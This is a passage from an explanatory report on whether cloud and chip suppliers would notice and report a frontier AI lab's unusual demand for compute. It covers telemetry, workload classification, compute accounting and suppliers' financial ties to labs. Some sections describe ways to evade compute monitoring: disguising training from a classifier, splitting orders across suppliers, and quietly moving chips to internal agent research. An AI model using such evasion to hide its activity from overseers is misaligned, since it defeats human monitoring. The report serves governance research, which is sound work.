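# Would cloud providers and chip suppliers report a frontier AI lab's unusual demand for computing power?

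## Who supplies frontier labs, and what reporting a client would mean

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They need very large numbers of specialised chips, and most labs rent a good part of these from other firms. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Oracle also rents capacity to labs, as do neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips. In this report, "supplier" means any of these cloud and chip companies.

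Suppose a US lab has a multi-year contract with a cloud provider, and its orders have grown at about the pace both sides planned. One week the lab asks to double its capacity as soon as chips are free. It has no product launch coming up, and its staff will say only that the chips are for internal research. The lab isn't breaking any law. The provider can accept the order, refuse it or ask for more detail, and it also has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the two companies. The request is an example of unusual demand, meaning an order or pattern of use that departs from what the supplier expected based on the client's contracts and past growth.

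### From the chip designer to the lab

Several companies help supply the computing power a lab uses. Nvidia designs chips and has them made, mostly by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn mount the chips in racks with memory, networking and cooling equipment. A data-centre owner provides the land, the building and the connection to the electricity grid. The cloud provider installs the servers, links them into a cluster and sells access to it over the network. The lab runs its own software on the cluster.

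Labs rent computing power to save money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud firms could help governments oversee AI, cites the large upfront cost of a data centre and the economies of scale that favour big operators. According to the study, training a large model also requires chips in one physical place, which pushes the work towards a small number of very large sites.

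The roles in a frontier lab's supply chain can be combined in one company or split among several. Google designs chips, owns data centres, rents out cloud capacity and is the parent of a frontier lab. At Abilene in Texas, by contrast, Crusoe developed the data centre, Oracle runs it as a cloud provider with Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI uses the capacity. Knowledge of what a lab is doing is therefore spread across companies. A chip designer knows how many chips it has shipped to a cloud company but may not know which client will use them, while the owner of a building sees the electricity bill. The cloud provider knows the client, the contract and something about how the machines run, so it is usually the firm best placed to notice a change.

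How much a cloud provider notices depends on the type of contract. The simplest is hourly rental, in which a customer starts machines when it needs them. A jump in use shows up on the bill almost at once. But providers seldom have tens of thousands of linked chips standing idle, so a frontier lab cannot meet its main needs this way.

Labs rely much more on reserved capacity, committing to pay for a stated number of chips for months or years whether they use them or not. To get more, a lab has to negotiate, and the provider's sales staff and engineers will normally learn something about the purpose. But it can change how it uses its existing chips without asking anyone. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how AI agents are changing its own research, describes one such change. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might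 have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent in the workloads OpenAI analysed, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. This left the total largely unchanged, so a supplier that watched only the number of chips in use would have seen almost no sign of the shift.

Some clients lease a whole data centre. If the tenant brings its own servers, the building's owner sees little beyond power consumption and deliveries. If a cloud company also operates the hardware, it knows roughly what it would know if the tenant had reserved capacity. In both arrangements the tenant can fill the site over time without making a new request, so the next clear signal comes when it asks for a second building.

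A lab can also build its own data centre, as xAI did in Memphis. No cloud provider is then involved, and the outsiders who might notice a sudden expansion are the chip designer, the server maker and the electricity company. Heim and colleagues count such in-house capacity as compute provision too, because a company could otherwise escape oversight by labelling its use as internal. Google supplies computing power to its own AI lab, so if it reported the lab's demand, it would be reporting on part of its own group.

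The hard case for a supplier is thus a lab with reserved capacity that suddenly wants much more. An outside firm then receives the request, can see that it is unusual, and can choose how to respond.

### Why a request for more chips might matter

Labs use chips to train models, to run experiments and for inference, which means running a trained model. Much of this inference serves customers, but some serves the lab's own researchers, who increasingly hand over coding and experiments to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Each agent uses computing power while it works, and the experiments it launches use more. A lab with capable agents can start more copies without having to find and hire more researchers, as long as it has the chips.

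This is why a rise in demand for internal work could be an early sign that AI is taking over a lab's research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how labs divide their computing power among activities, since automation could shift it towards running models for the lab's own use. The shift could come well before any product does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that labs have strong incentives to use their most capable systems internally for work too strategically important or too risky to expose to outsiders, and lists AI research as a possible use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study, quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman on the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 that would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip.

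OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached that goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As of mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. Anthropic published a different measure later in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully on its own.

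Both numbers are self-reported, and neither measures how much faster research is going. An agent's running time is weak evidence of the value of its work, and OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's percentage depends on its own model's judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had separate Claude models rate the degree of automation. Tom's Hardware also complained that an earlier Anthropic report didn't break down how much recent progress came from AI improving AI and how much from extra computing power, more data and human-led research.

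A warning would be useful because AI systems might one day design their own successors without human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic describes this future in *When AI builds itself*, the report that Tom's Hardware was discussing. The pace of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. It also expects partial automation to run into bottlenecks elsewhere, and reports that human review of code has already become one. A lab could therefore buy a great many chips for its agents and speed up less than a supplier would expect from the order.

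A large order also doesn't show that a lab is automating anything. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. The lab in the example may be preparing a big training run, or it may have money to spend and fear that chips will be scarce next year. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with the inference that serves customers, because a company that is simply growing should need more of both. They note that this ratio can mislead too, since it also changes with market conditions, investors' demands and gains in efficiency. They also observe that pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, takes months of planning and dedicated reservations of hardware. An urgent request without such preparation fits a training run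 less well, though it could equally come from a delayed delivery at another supplier.

A single order is weak evidence, but it is interesting because it can reach someone outside the lab early. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, stress how little policymakers and the public can see of the models that labs use internally. Most of what is known comes from the labs, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its degree of automation for fear of government intervention. A supplier's records could show whether the lab's account of its computing power is roughly true, though they could not settle how capable an internal system is.

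### Flagging, silence and concealment

The provider in the example has three broad options: it can flag the demand, stay silent or conceal it. Flagging means telling a government about a client's unusual demand without having been ordered to. The provider's lawyers might, for instance, call the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced models, and describe the request. Staying silent means saying nothing about the demand when no law requires a report. The provider would fill the order without contacting an official. Concealing means hiding, misdescribing or denying the demand when somebody asks or when a report is due. The provider would be doing this if an investigator later asked whether any client had sharply increased its orders for internal research, and it answered no.

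These acts carry different legal risks. A firm that flags a client may break a promise of confidentiality, even if its suspicion is correct. A firm that stays silent about a lawful client ordinarily breaches no legal obligation if it has no duty to report. Concealment can be an offence even if the demand was innocent, because the wrong lies in deceiving the authority.

Flagging, silence and concealment differ just as much in motive. To flag an order, a provider needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the risk of angering a client whose contract may be worth a great deal, but it can stay silent without any reason. It may say nothing because it wants to protect its revenue, but also because it thinks the order is harmless, because it does not know whom to call, or because the one employee who noticed did not think reporting was her job. These cases look the same from outside, so the absence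 of reports is poor evidence that suppliers are hiding something. Concealment requires somebody to decide to mislead, usually with legal advice at hand about the penalties, so showing why a supplier would prefer to keep quiet does not show that it would lie.

A provider that openly declines to answer an official's informal question has not concealed anything, since the official knows that the answer is missing. A provider that gives a true but evasive reply, such as that its total sales to AI companies are in line with forecasts, comes much closer to concealment. The law can also change what counts as concealment. If a legislature introduces a duty to report unusual orders, a supplier that knowingly leaves one out of its return is concealing it, even if keeping quiet about the same order would not have been concealment before.

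Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting. They think that in many cases a provider should hold information internally and hand it over only in response to a request under existing legal authority. In other cases, such as a very large training run, they think regulators may choose to require a report without a prior request. A provider that stores its usage data and volunteers none of it is staying silent, but the stored data lets it answer truthfully later.

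### Telling someone other than a government

Suppliers also disclose demand to investors, through company accounts and earnings calls, where they have good reason to advertise large orders. These disclosures mostly give totals, which help investors value the supplier's shares but reveal little about which client wants the chips or what for. An official who reads the same accounts learns no more than investors do, so a supplier can be open with the stock market without alerting the government to a particular lab's unusual demand.

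Press reports reach everybody, including the lab's competitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that if the public learned of a marked shift towards internal use at one lab, its rivals might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. They recommend that labs share the more sensitive details with regulators or with third parties bound to secrecy. Chan and colleagues likewise want governments to build systems for confidential reporting, possibly in the form of totals for the whole industry, and suggest the division of computing power as a promising subject for such reports. Both papers are about disclosure by labs, but the reasoning also applies to suppliers. A leak might alert an official sooner than a formal report would, but it might also set off the race that the official would want to prevent.

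Finally, the provider can ask the lab why it needs, for example, twice as many chips. This is an ordinary business question, and the provider may need the answer anyway to plan power and networking. The answer may resolve the concern, but it may also be false, and the provider has limited means of checking it. The lab would also learn from the question that the provider had noticed its demand. A lab with something to hide could then spread its next orders over several suppliers so that none of them sees an unusual one.

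## What a supplier can see, and when demand counts as unusual

A cloud provider collects data about its clients to bill them, keep the machines running and catch fraud. Heim and colleagues listed the types of data collected, using companies' privacy policies and interviews with providers, and worked out what each type could reveal about an AI developer. The table shows the parts of their list that matter when the provider already knows who the client is.

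| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it could tell a provider about a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of access | Yes | The most computing the lab could have done |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Which machines are working together, and roughly how hard |
| Machine measurements | Chip activity, memory traffic | Some do | Whether the chips are training a model, and how many operations they perform |
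| Contents of the work | Code, data, training settings | Normally no | Which model the lab is running, and on what data |

Billing data is the hardest of these for a client to falsify, since the provider produces it. But a lab with reserved capacity pays the same whether its chips are busy or idle, so the provider can learn little from the bill about how the lab used them. To learn more, the provider needs telemetry, meaning automatic measurements from the hardware.

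Network equipment measures how much data enters and leaves the cluster. It also shows which machines are exchanging data, a sign that they are working on the same job. Power draw rises considerably when a chip starts work, but not in proportion to the amount of computing, so a provider has to calibrate power readings for each type of hardware. The most exact measurements come from counters on the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to monitor and restrict AI chips, notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and the data passing between chips. Its designers meant these counters for debugging, and Ansari doubts that they would withstand determined tampering.

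Power monitoring is the main source of information for the owner of a leased building. Ansari considers it good enough today to spot large computing sites, but says that power data alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. A landlord whose tenant is a frontier lab can assume the work is AI, but still can't reliably tell from power data whether the chips are training a model or running one for customers.

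### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from telemetry whether chips are training a model, serving users (inference) or doing something else. Heim and colleagues think it is probably feasible for large training runs and large-scale inference. In a big training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet. In six interviews, providers told the researchers that they often already collect such measurements to understand clients' jobs and improve the service.

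Earlier researchers trained classifiers on more than 3,000 recorded jobs from an MIT computing cluster, and the classifiers could tell which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that a commercial provider would do as well, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few types of hardware. They add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when an error could mean reporting an innocent client to a regulator. In April 2026 Ansari also objected that nobody had systematically tested the method against clients who deliberately disguise their work.

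Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, their classifier reads nine measurements that Nvidia chips provide by default, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The readings don't slow the chips and contain none of the client's code, data or model. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine types of chip, about 117 chip-hours in all. On runs excluded from its training data, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time about whether a chip was training a model.

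The classifier also misclassified 3.06 percent of the other work as training. At that rate, a provider would get about 31 false alarms from every 1,000 30-second samples of work that wasn't training. The provider could combine many samples before drawing a conclusion. It could also set a higher confidence threshold for labeling work as training, but it would then miss some real cases.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds. In each round they wrote new ways of disguising training, tested them and retrained the classifier on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would handle an unforeseen disguise, they repeatedly left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. Its average accuracy was 95.2 percent when the evader did not know the classifier's inner workings, and it caught at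 least 99.6 percent of training that ran on several chips. It did much worse, at 43 to 87 percent, against disguises by an evader who had studied the inner workings of the previous version.

Training is hard to hide because it takes more computing than inference. A model in training first computes an answer, then works backwards through the calculation to adjust itself, and the backward step takes about twice as much computing as the forward one. Training on a given amount of text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it. A client can spread that energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

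These results answer part of Ansari's objection. The tests used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a frontier training run uses, and the researchers assumed that nobody could tamper with the measurements. They argue that training is easier to detect on many chips than on one, which would favour a large provider, but they haven't tested this at the scale of a frontier lab. For a lab breaking no law and with little reason to disguise its work, the accuracy on ordinary work matters more.

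A bigger problem is that the classifier only separates training from everything else. It can't distinguish a lab's research agents from a chatbot with millions of users, because both run on inference. Network traffic might help tell them apart, since answers to customers have to leave the cluster while much of an agent's work can stay inside it. But agents also use the internet, so low outside traffic would be a hint at best.

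Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also ask clients to declare what they will use the chips for and compare the declaration with the telemetry, which would give providers a partial check on what a lab tells them. If a lab says it needs more chips for a training run but then uses them for inference for the next two months, the provider has grounds to ask again. A declaration of "internal research", however, would fit almost any pattern of use.

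Telemetry cannot settle more detailed questions, such as what data a lab is training on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A provider would have to see the client's code or data, and providers normally design their systems so that they can't. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, with further development, will let a lab prove a particular fact to its provider or a regulator without revealing the rest. The technique runs a program in a sealed-off part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, and the hardware can issue a signed statement about what ran there. The lab would have to cooperate, so a provider could not use the technique to discover something the lab wanted to keep private.

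### Adding up a client's computing

A provider can also estimate how much computing a client has done, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed and by how long the client had them. This gives an upper limit, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For a realistic total, the provider also multiplies by utilisation, the share of their maximum speed that the chips reach. It can assume a typical utilisation or estimate it from telemetry.

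Heim and colleagues apply this to a threshold of 10^26 operations. A US executive order of 2023, which the government revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above that size. They estimate that a developer would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, at a utilisation of 34 percent, to reach the threshold. They don't state the chip's speed. Assuming a maximum of 989 trillion operations per second, a common figure for the H100 when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, and with 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, the sum is:

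60,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.34 ≈ 1.57 × 10^26 operations

The result is 57 percent above the threshold. The two figures would match if each chip's maximum speed were about 630 trillion operations per second, so Heim and colleagues may have assumed a lower speed or left a generous margin. At 989 trillion, the same chips would pass 10^26 operations after about 57 days.

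A provider that had only the bill would not know utilisation, so it could calculate only an upper limit of 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That limit is compatible with one training run far above the threshold, a dozen smaller runs, or three months of inference. Measuring utilisation would give the provider a better total, but it would still need workload classification to work out how much of that total was training.

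### What a chip maker can see

A chip maker learns about demand mainly from customers' orders and forecasts. It needs these well in advance to book manufacturing, so it may know that a cloud company is planning a large cluster long before it is built. It also has delivery addresses for what it ships directly, and operators contact it when something breaks. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026), Huang told shareholders that smugglers cannot get Nvidia's support or repairs. Denying them help would require Nvidia to know something about who is asking for it.

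Intermediaries make it harder for a supplier to see who uses its hardware. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, describes Nvidia hardware that journalists traced to a data centre in Shanghai. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that the servers had first gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Nvidia's hardware also reaches US labs through similar intermediaries.

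Nvidia also has a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional service for operators who wanted to monitor their own chips. The operator installs a small program on its machines, which sends readings to an Nvidia web portal where the operator can view them. According to a technical post Nvidia published in May 2026, the readings include power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, the state of connections between chips, errors and software settings. On newer chips, the tool can also check that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its built-in software. It cannot change how the chips run.

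Nvidia has since made the tool a condition of business for some foreign operators, because the US government is worried about chips being smuggled to China. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies there had to sign up for the tool to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds from outside the US, so that they could prove which chips they had and where when US export control officials audited them. It said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, but some operators may want to comply anyway. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive whose company has a hub in Malaysia and would gladly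 install the tool if that helped it get approval for chips.

This requirement does not apply to a US cloud provider that serves a US lab. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, even where an operator has installed the tool. The readings overlap with those that Rahman and Tajdari used, so a person with access to them could probably tell training from other work, but they would not show why the lab was training a model or what its agents were doing. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a separate Nvidia product, Base Command, schedules jobs and organises datasets.

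### A baseline that keeps moving

To decide whether a lab's growth is unusual, a supplier needs to know how much growth to expect. A fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Ansari cites earlier research which found that the computing power used in frontier training runs had doubled about every six months. If that trend continued from early 2024, when Heim and colleagues made their estimate, to the autumn of 2026, frontier runs would have come to use about 32 times as much computing power.

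The definition of unusual demand uses a better baseline, the client's own contracts and past growth. A provider can measure a departure from this baseline by how many months ahead of schedule the client is. Suppose a lab used 100,000 chips in January and has been doubling its demand every six months. The provider would expect it to want 200,000 by July and 400,000 by the following January. If the lab asks for 400,000 in July, it is six months early. In general, the number of months early is the doubling time in months multiplied by log2(R), where R is the amount requested divided by the amount expected. If the lab had signed a contract a year before for 400,000 chips in July, its request would be on schedule.

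The calculation is only as accurate as its growth rate. The six-month figure describes training runs across the industry, while a particular lab's demand also includes inference and may grow faster or slower. A lab's demand also grows in steps, because capacity arrives a building at a time. The supplier should count computing power rather than chips, since a new chip can do the work of several old ones. It also has to choose how many months early demand must be to count as unusual. A low limit would flag every ambitious expansion, while a high one could miss a gradual acceleration, especially if the supplier treats each order it accepts as part of the baseline for the next.

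A client's use of computing power can also be unusual without any new order. A provider would have to compare the client's current mix of training and inference with its past mix, and check whether a request came with the usual notice. The lab in the opening example would stand out for both the size and the urgency of its request.

### Four hard cases

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed a computing deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. DataCenterNews US called it Anthropic's biggest, linked it to the growth of Claude and said that it would add capacity in the US from 2027. Even with that explanation, an order this large may count as unusual, because the definition is based on how the order compares with what the supplier expected, regardless of the client's reasons. Otherwise, any lab could make its order count as ordinary by supplying a good explanation. The explanation matters when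 the supplier decides whether to call an official about the order. The supplier can later check whether inference and outside traffic have grown in line with the explanation, but for capacity that arrives in 2027 it can do so only long after the order.

If a lab moves chips from serving users to research, its bill stays the same. OpenAI's reallocation away from Astra showed how quickly a lab can move chips, though that move was between models. The definition covers a move to research as a change in the pattern of use, but whether the provider notices depends on what the lab runs on the chips next. If the lab trains a model, workload classification would probably detect it, provided the provider collects the measurements and looks at them. If the lab runs research agents, the chips are still doing inference, and the provider may see only a fall in outside traffic. A lab has the most reason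 to move chips to research when its agents have become good at it, so the provider could miss the change an official would most want to hear about.

Labs often rent from more than one supplier; Anthropic, for example, uses both Amazon and Google. If a lab needs 200,000 more chips and orders 50,000 from each of four suppliers, each order may be in line with expected growth even though the total is not. Ansari notes that billing records cover one provider at a time. Heim and colleagues advise providers to record how fast a client is computing as well as how much it has done in total, because the speed can reveal work on a frontier scale even when each provider handles only part of it. According to research cited by Rahman and Tajdari, it is possible to detect a training run split between providers if each provider can classify the work on its own chips, though somebody would still have to combine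 the results. Nvidia has a wider view of the market than any single cloud company, but it doesn't sell the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A provider can also see a sudden jump in demand when a lab's total hasn't changed, because the lab has moved work from another cloud.

A lab can also become more capable without buying more chips. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe how developers improve AI systems after training, often at low cost, by giving them better tools and software. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for instance, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Models can also do better when they use more computing on each problem, and a lab can take the chips for this from other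 work. The lab's total demand doesn't have to rise in any of these cases, so a supplier may have nothing unusual to report, and a better baseline would not help. If a lab finds a way to train its models with half the computing, it can run twice as many experiments on the chips it already has, while its provider sees the same bill, the same power draw and much the same mix of work.

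## Suppliers as owners of labs and as sellers to them

A supplier that notices a lab's unusual demand for computing power may own shares in that lab, and it usually hopes to sell the lab much more in the coming years. Both interests could discourage the supplier from reporting the demand, but they also give it reasons to care whether the lab is safe and can pay its bills.

### Who owns part of which lab

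OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, after a restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The percentages for Anthropic come from an amended filing for its stock-market listing, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares* gives Nvidia's investment in OpenAI and the holdings in SpaceX, which owns xAI. Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* lists Amazon among OpenAI's investors, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists Nvidia among the buyers of Anthropic's shares.

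| Supplier | Lab | Stake | Date | Rights, where public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27 percent, before later share issues | October 2025 | Licence to models and products |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Part of a funding round of up to $110 billion | February 2026 | |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion invested | February 2026 | |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7 percent after the listing | November 2026 | No votes, board seat or observer |
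| Google | Anthropic | 13.7 percent after the listing | November 2026 | No votes |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | One of seven buyers in a $26 billion share sale | November 2026 | |
| Google | xAI, through SpaceX | Shares worth $94 billion | June 2026 | |
| Nvidia | xAI, through SpaceX | Shares worth $21 billion | June 2026 | |

Microsoft's 27 percent is out of date. When a company issues new shares, existing owners who don't buy any own a smaller percentage of it. Earlier funding rounds had already reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5 percent. According to Windows Central, Microsoft did not invest in the February 2026 round, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion. If investors put in the full $110 billion at that price, Microsoft's 27 percent shrank to about 23 percent, whether or not the $730 billion included the new money. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T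 valuation*, reported another round in November, which would reduce existing owners' stakes by less than 1 percent.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is harder to state, partly because much of its investment is in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If Amazon exchanged them all, it would own 23.8 percent. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon's ownership is capped at 12 percent, a limit Amazon has chosen not to waive, and Google's at 14.99 percent. A holding of 14.7 percent would exceed the 12 percent cap if both counted the same shares, so they probably use different totals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report from before the listing, put Amazon's stake at about 9 percent by a broader count of possible shares.

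These stakes bring little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. The founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Mint's *Explained: Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* adds that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, a person who attends board meetings without voting. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent, slightly less than Microsoft's.

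An owner that dislikes what a lab is doing with its chips therefore can't simply vote to stop it. It can complain to the lab, withhold new capacity or go to a government. Without a seat on the board, it has no automatic access to what the directors know about internal projects. Most of what it learns comes from its contracts, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the best documented.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreements

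Several terms of the 2025 agreement depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI announced an amended agreement on 27 April 2026 in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the two announcements.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud purchases | OpenAI will buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | No mention of the sum; Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
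| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Licence to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
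| Expert panel | Verifies any declaration of AGI by OpenAI | No mention |
| Compute thresholds | Apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares it | No mention |

Under the announced terms, the revenue share and the licence to models and products continue in changed form. Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

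The other terms are less certain, because the April announcement only briefly summarizes an amendment, and the omission of a term doesn't show that it has lapsed. The Azure commitment very probably stands, since it was a signed contract and Microsoft's total contracted future revenue has grown since April. The panel no longer decides when the revenue share ends, but it could still matter for the research licence if that part of the 2025 agreement is in force. The compute thresholds may also still apply, but they restrict Microsoft rather than OpenAI, and neither announcement mentions a duty to tell a government when a model crosses one.

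The change to the revenue share removed a reason for Microsoft to stay silent. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft would have lost its payments once the panel verified AGI, so it had a financial interest in OpenAI's progress being recognised late. Reporting that OpenAI had moved a great deal of computing power to automated research could have drawn attention to that progress. Since April, the payments have run through 2030 whether or not anybody verifies AGI. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts the share at 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and the cap at $38 billion. At that rate, Microsoft would reach the cap after $190 billion of OpenAI revenue. It would then benefit from OpenAI's further growth only through its shares, its licence and its cloud sales.

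The research licence is more important for what Microsoft can know. The 2025 announcement defines research as the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems, and gives models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. A lab might suddenly want more chips for such models. If the licence is still in force, Microsoft may be able to learn what an order for "internal research" is for without inferring it from telemetry. Microsoft could also use what it learned in its own products, so it would share in the benefits of the work it was in a position to report.

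### What the labs have promised to buy

OpenAI's largest reported commitment is $300 billion to Oracle. HotHardware also lists $250 billion for Azure and $38 billion for Amazon's cloud. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Google's figure was $114.5 billion in the version of the IPO filing that Anthropic submitted a week earlier.

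Anthropic also has large contracts with companies other than these three clouds. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports agreements worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use SpaceX's Nvidia chips. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts Anthropic's leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, so it has promised to spend about 17 times its annual revenue, in some cases over a decade or more.

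For a supplier, such promises become part of its remaining performance obligation, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* puts this at $677 billion for Microsoft's commercial business in the September 2026 quarter, up 73 percent in a year. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of the total at the end of 2025, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call. If that proportion hasn't changed, OpenAI's share is now about $305 billion. When an analyst on the call asked about this dependence, Microsoft's managers answered that OpenAI had signed multi-year contracts and that the other 55 percent came from a wide range of clients and had grown by 28 percent.

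Microsoft's current sales depend much less on OpenAI. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to its annual report as cited in Prior (2026), *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. By comparison, its cloud revenue was $54.5 billion in the March 2026 quarter alone. Losing OpenAI would therefore hurt Microsoft's growth plans far more than its present income. Oracle's exposure is probably worse, because its reported contract with OpenAI is larger and Oracle is a much smaller company. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* calls that contract the most-cited example of reliance on too few clients and says it has made analysts more cautious about Oracle.

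Nvidia's dependence on any one lab is harder to trace. Fortune reported in August 2025 that two unnamed customers provided 39 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. These customers bought directly from Nvidia but did not necessarily use the chips themselves. Cloud providers accounted for half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A lab that was angry with Nvidia would have to persuade its cloud providers to buy different chips, or move its work to providers that already had them.

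Public filings reveal only a little to outsiders about who depends on whom. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with filings that its suppliers, investors and hosts made to the US securities regulator that year. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships (Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX). Eight others, including the one with Nvidia, were named only in Anthropic's prospectus.

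### How an investment comes back as sales

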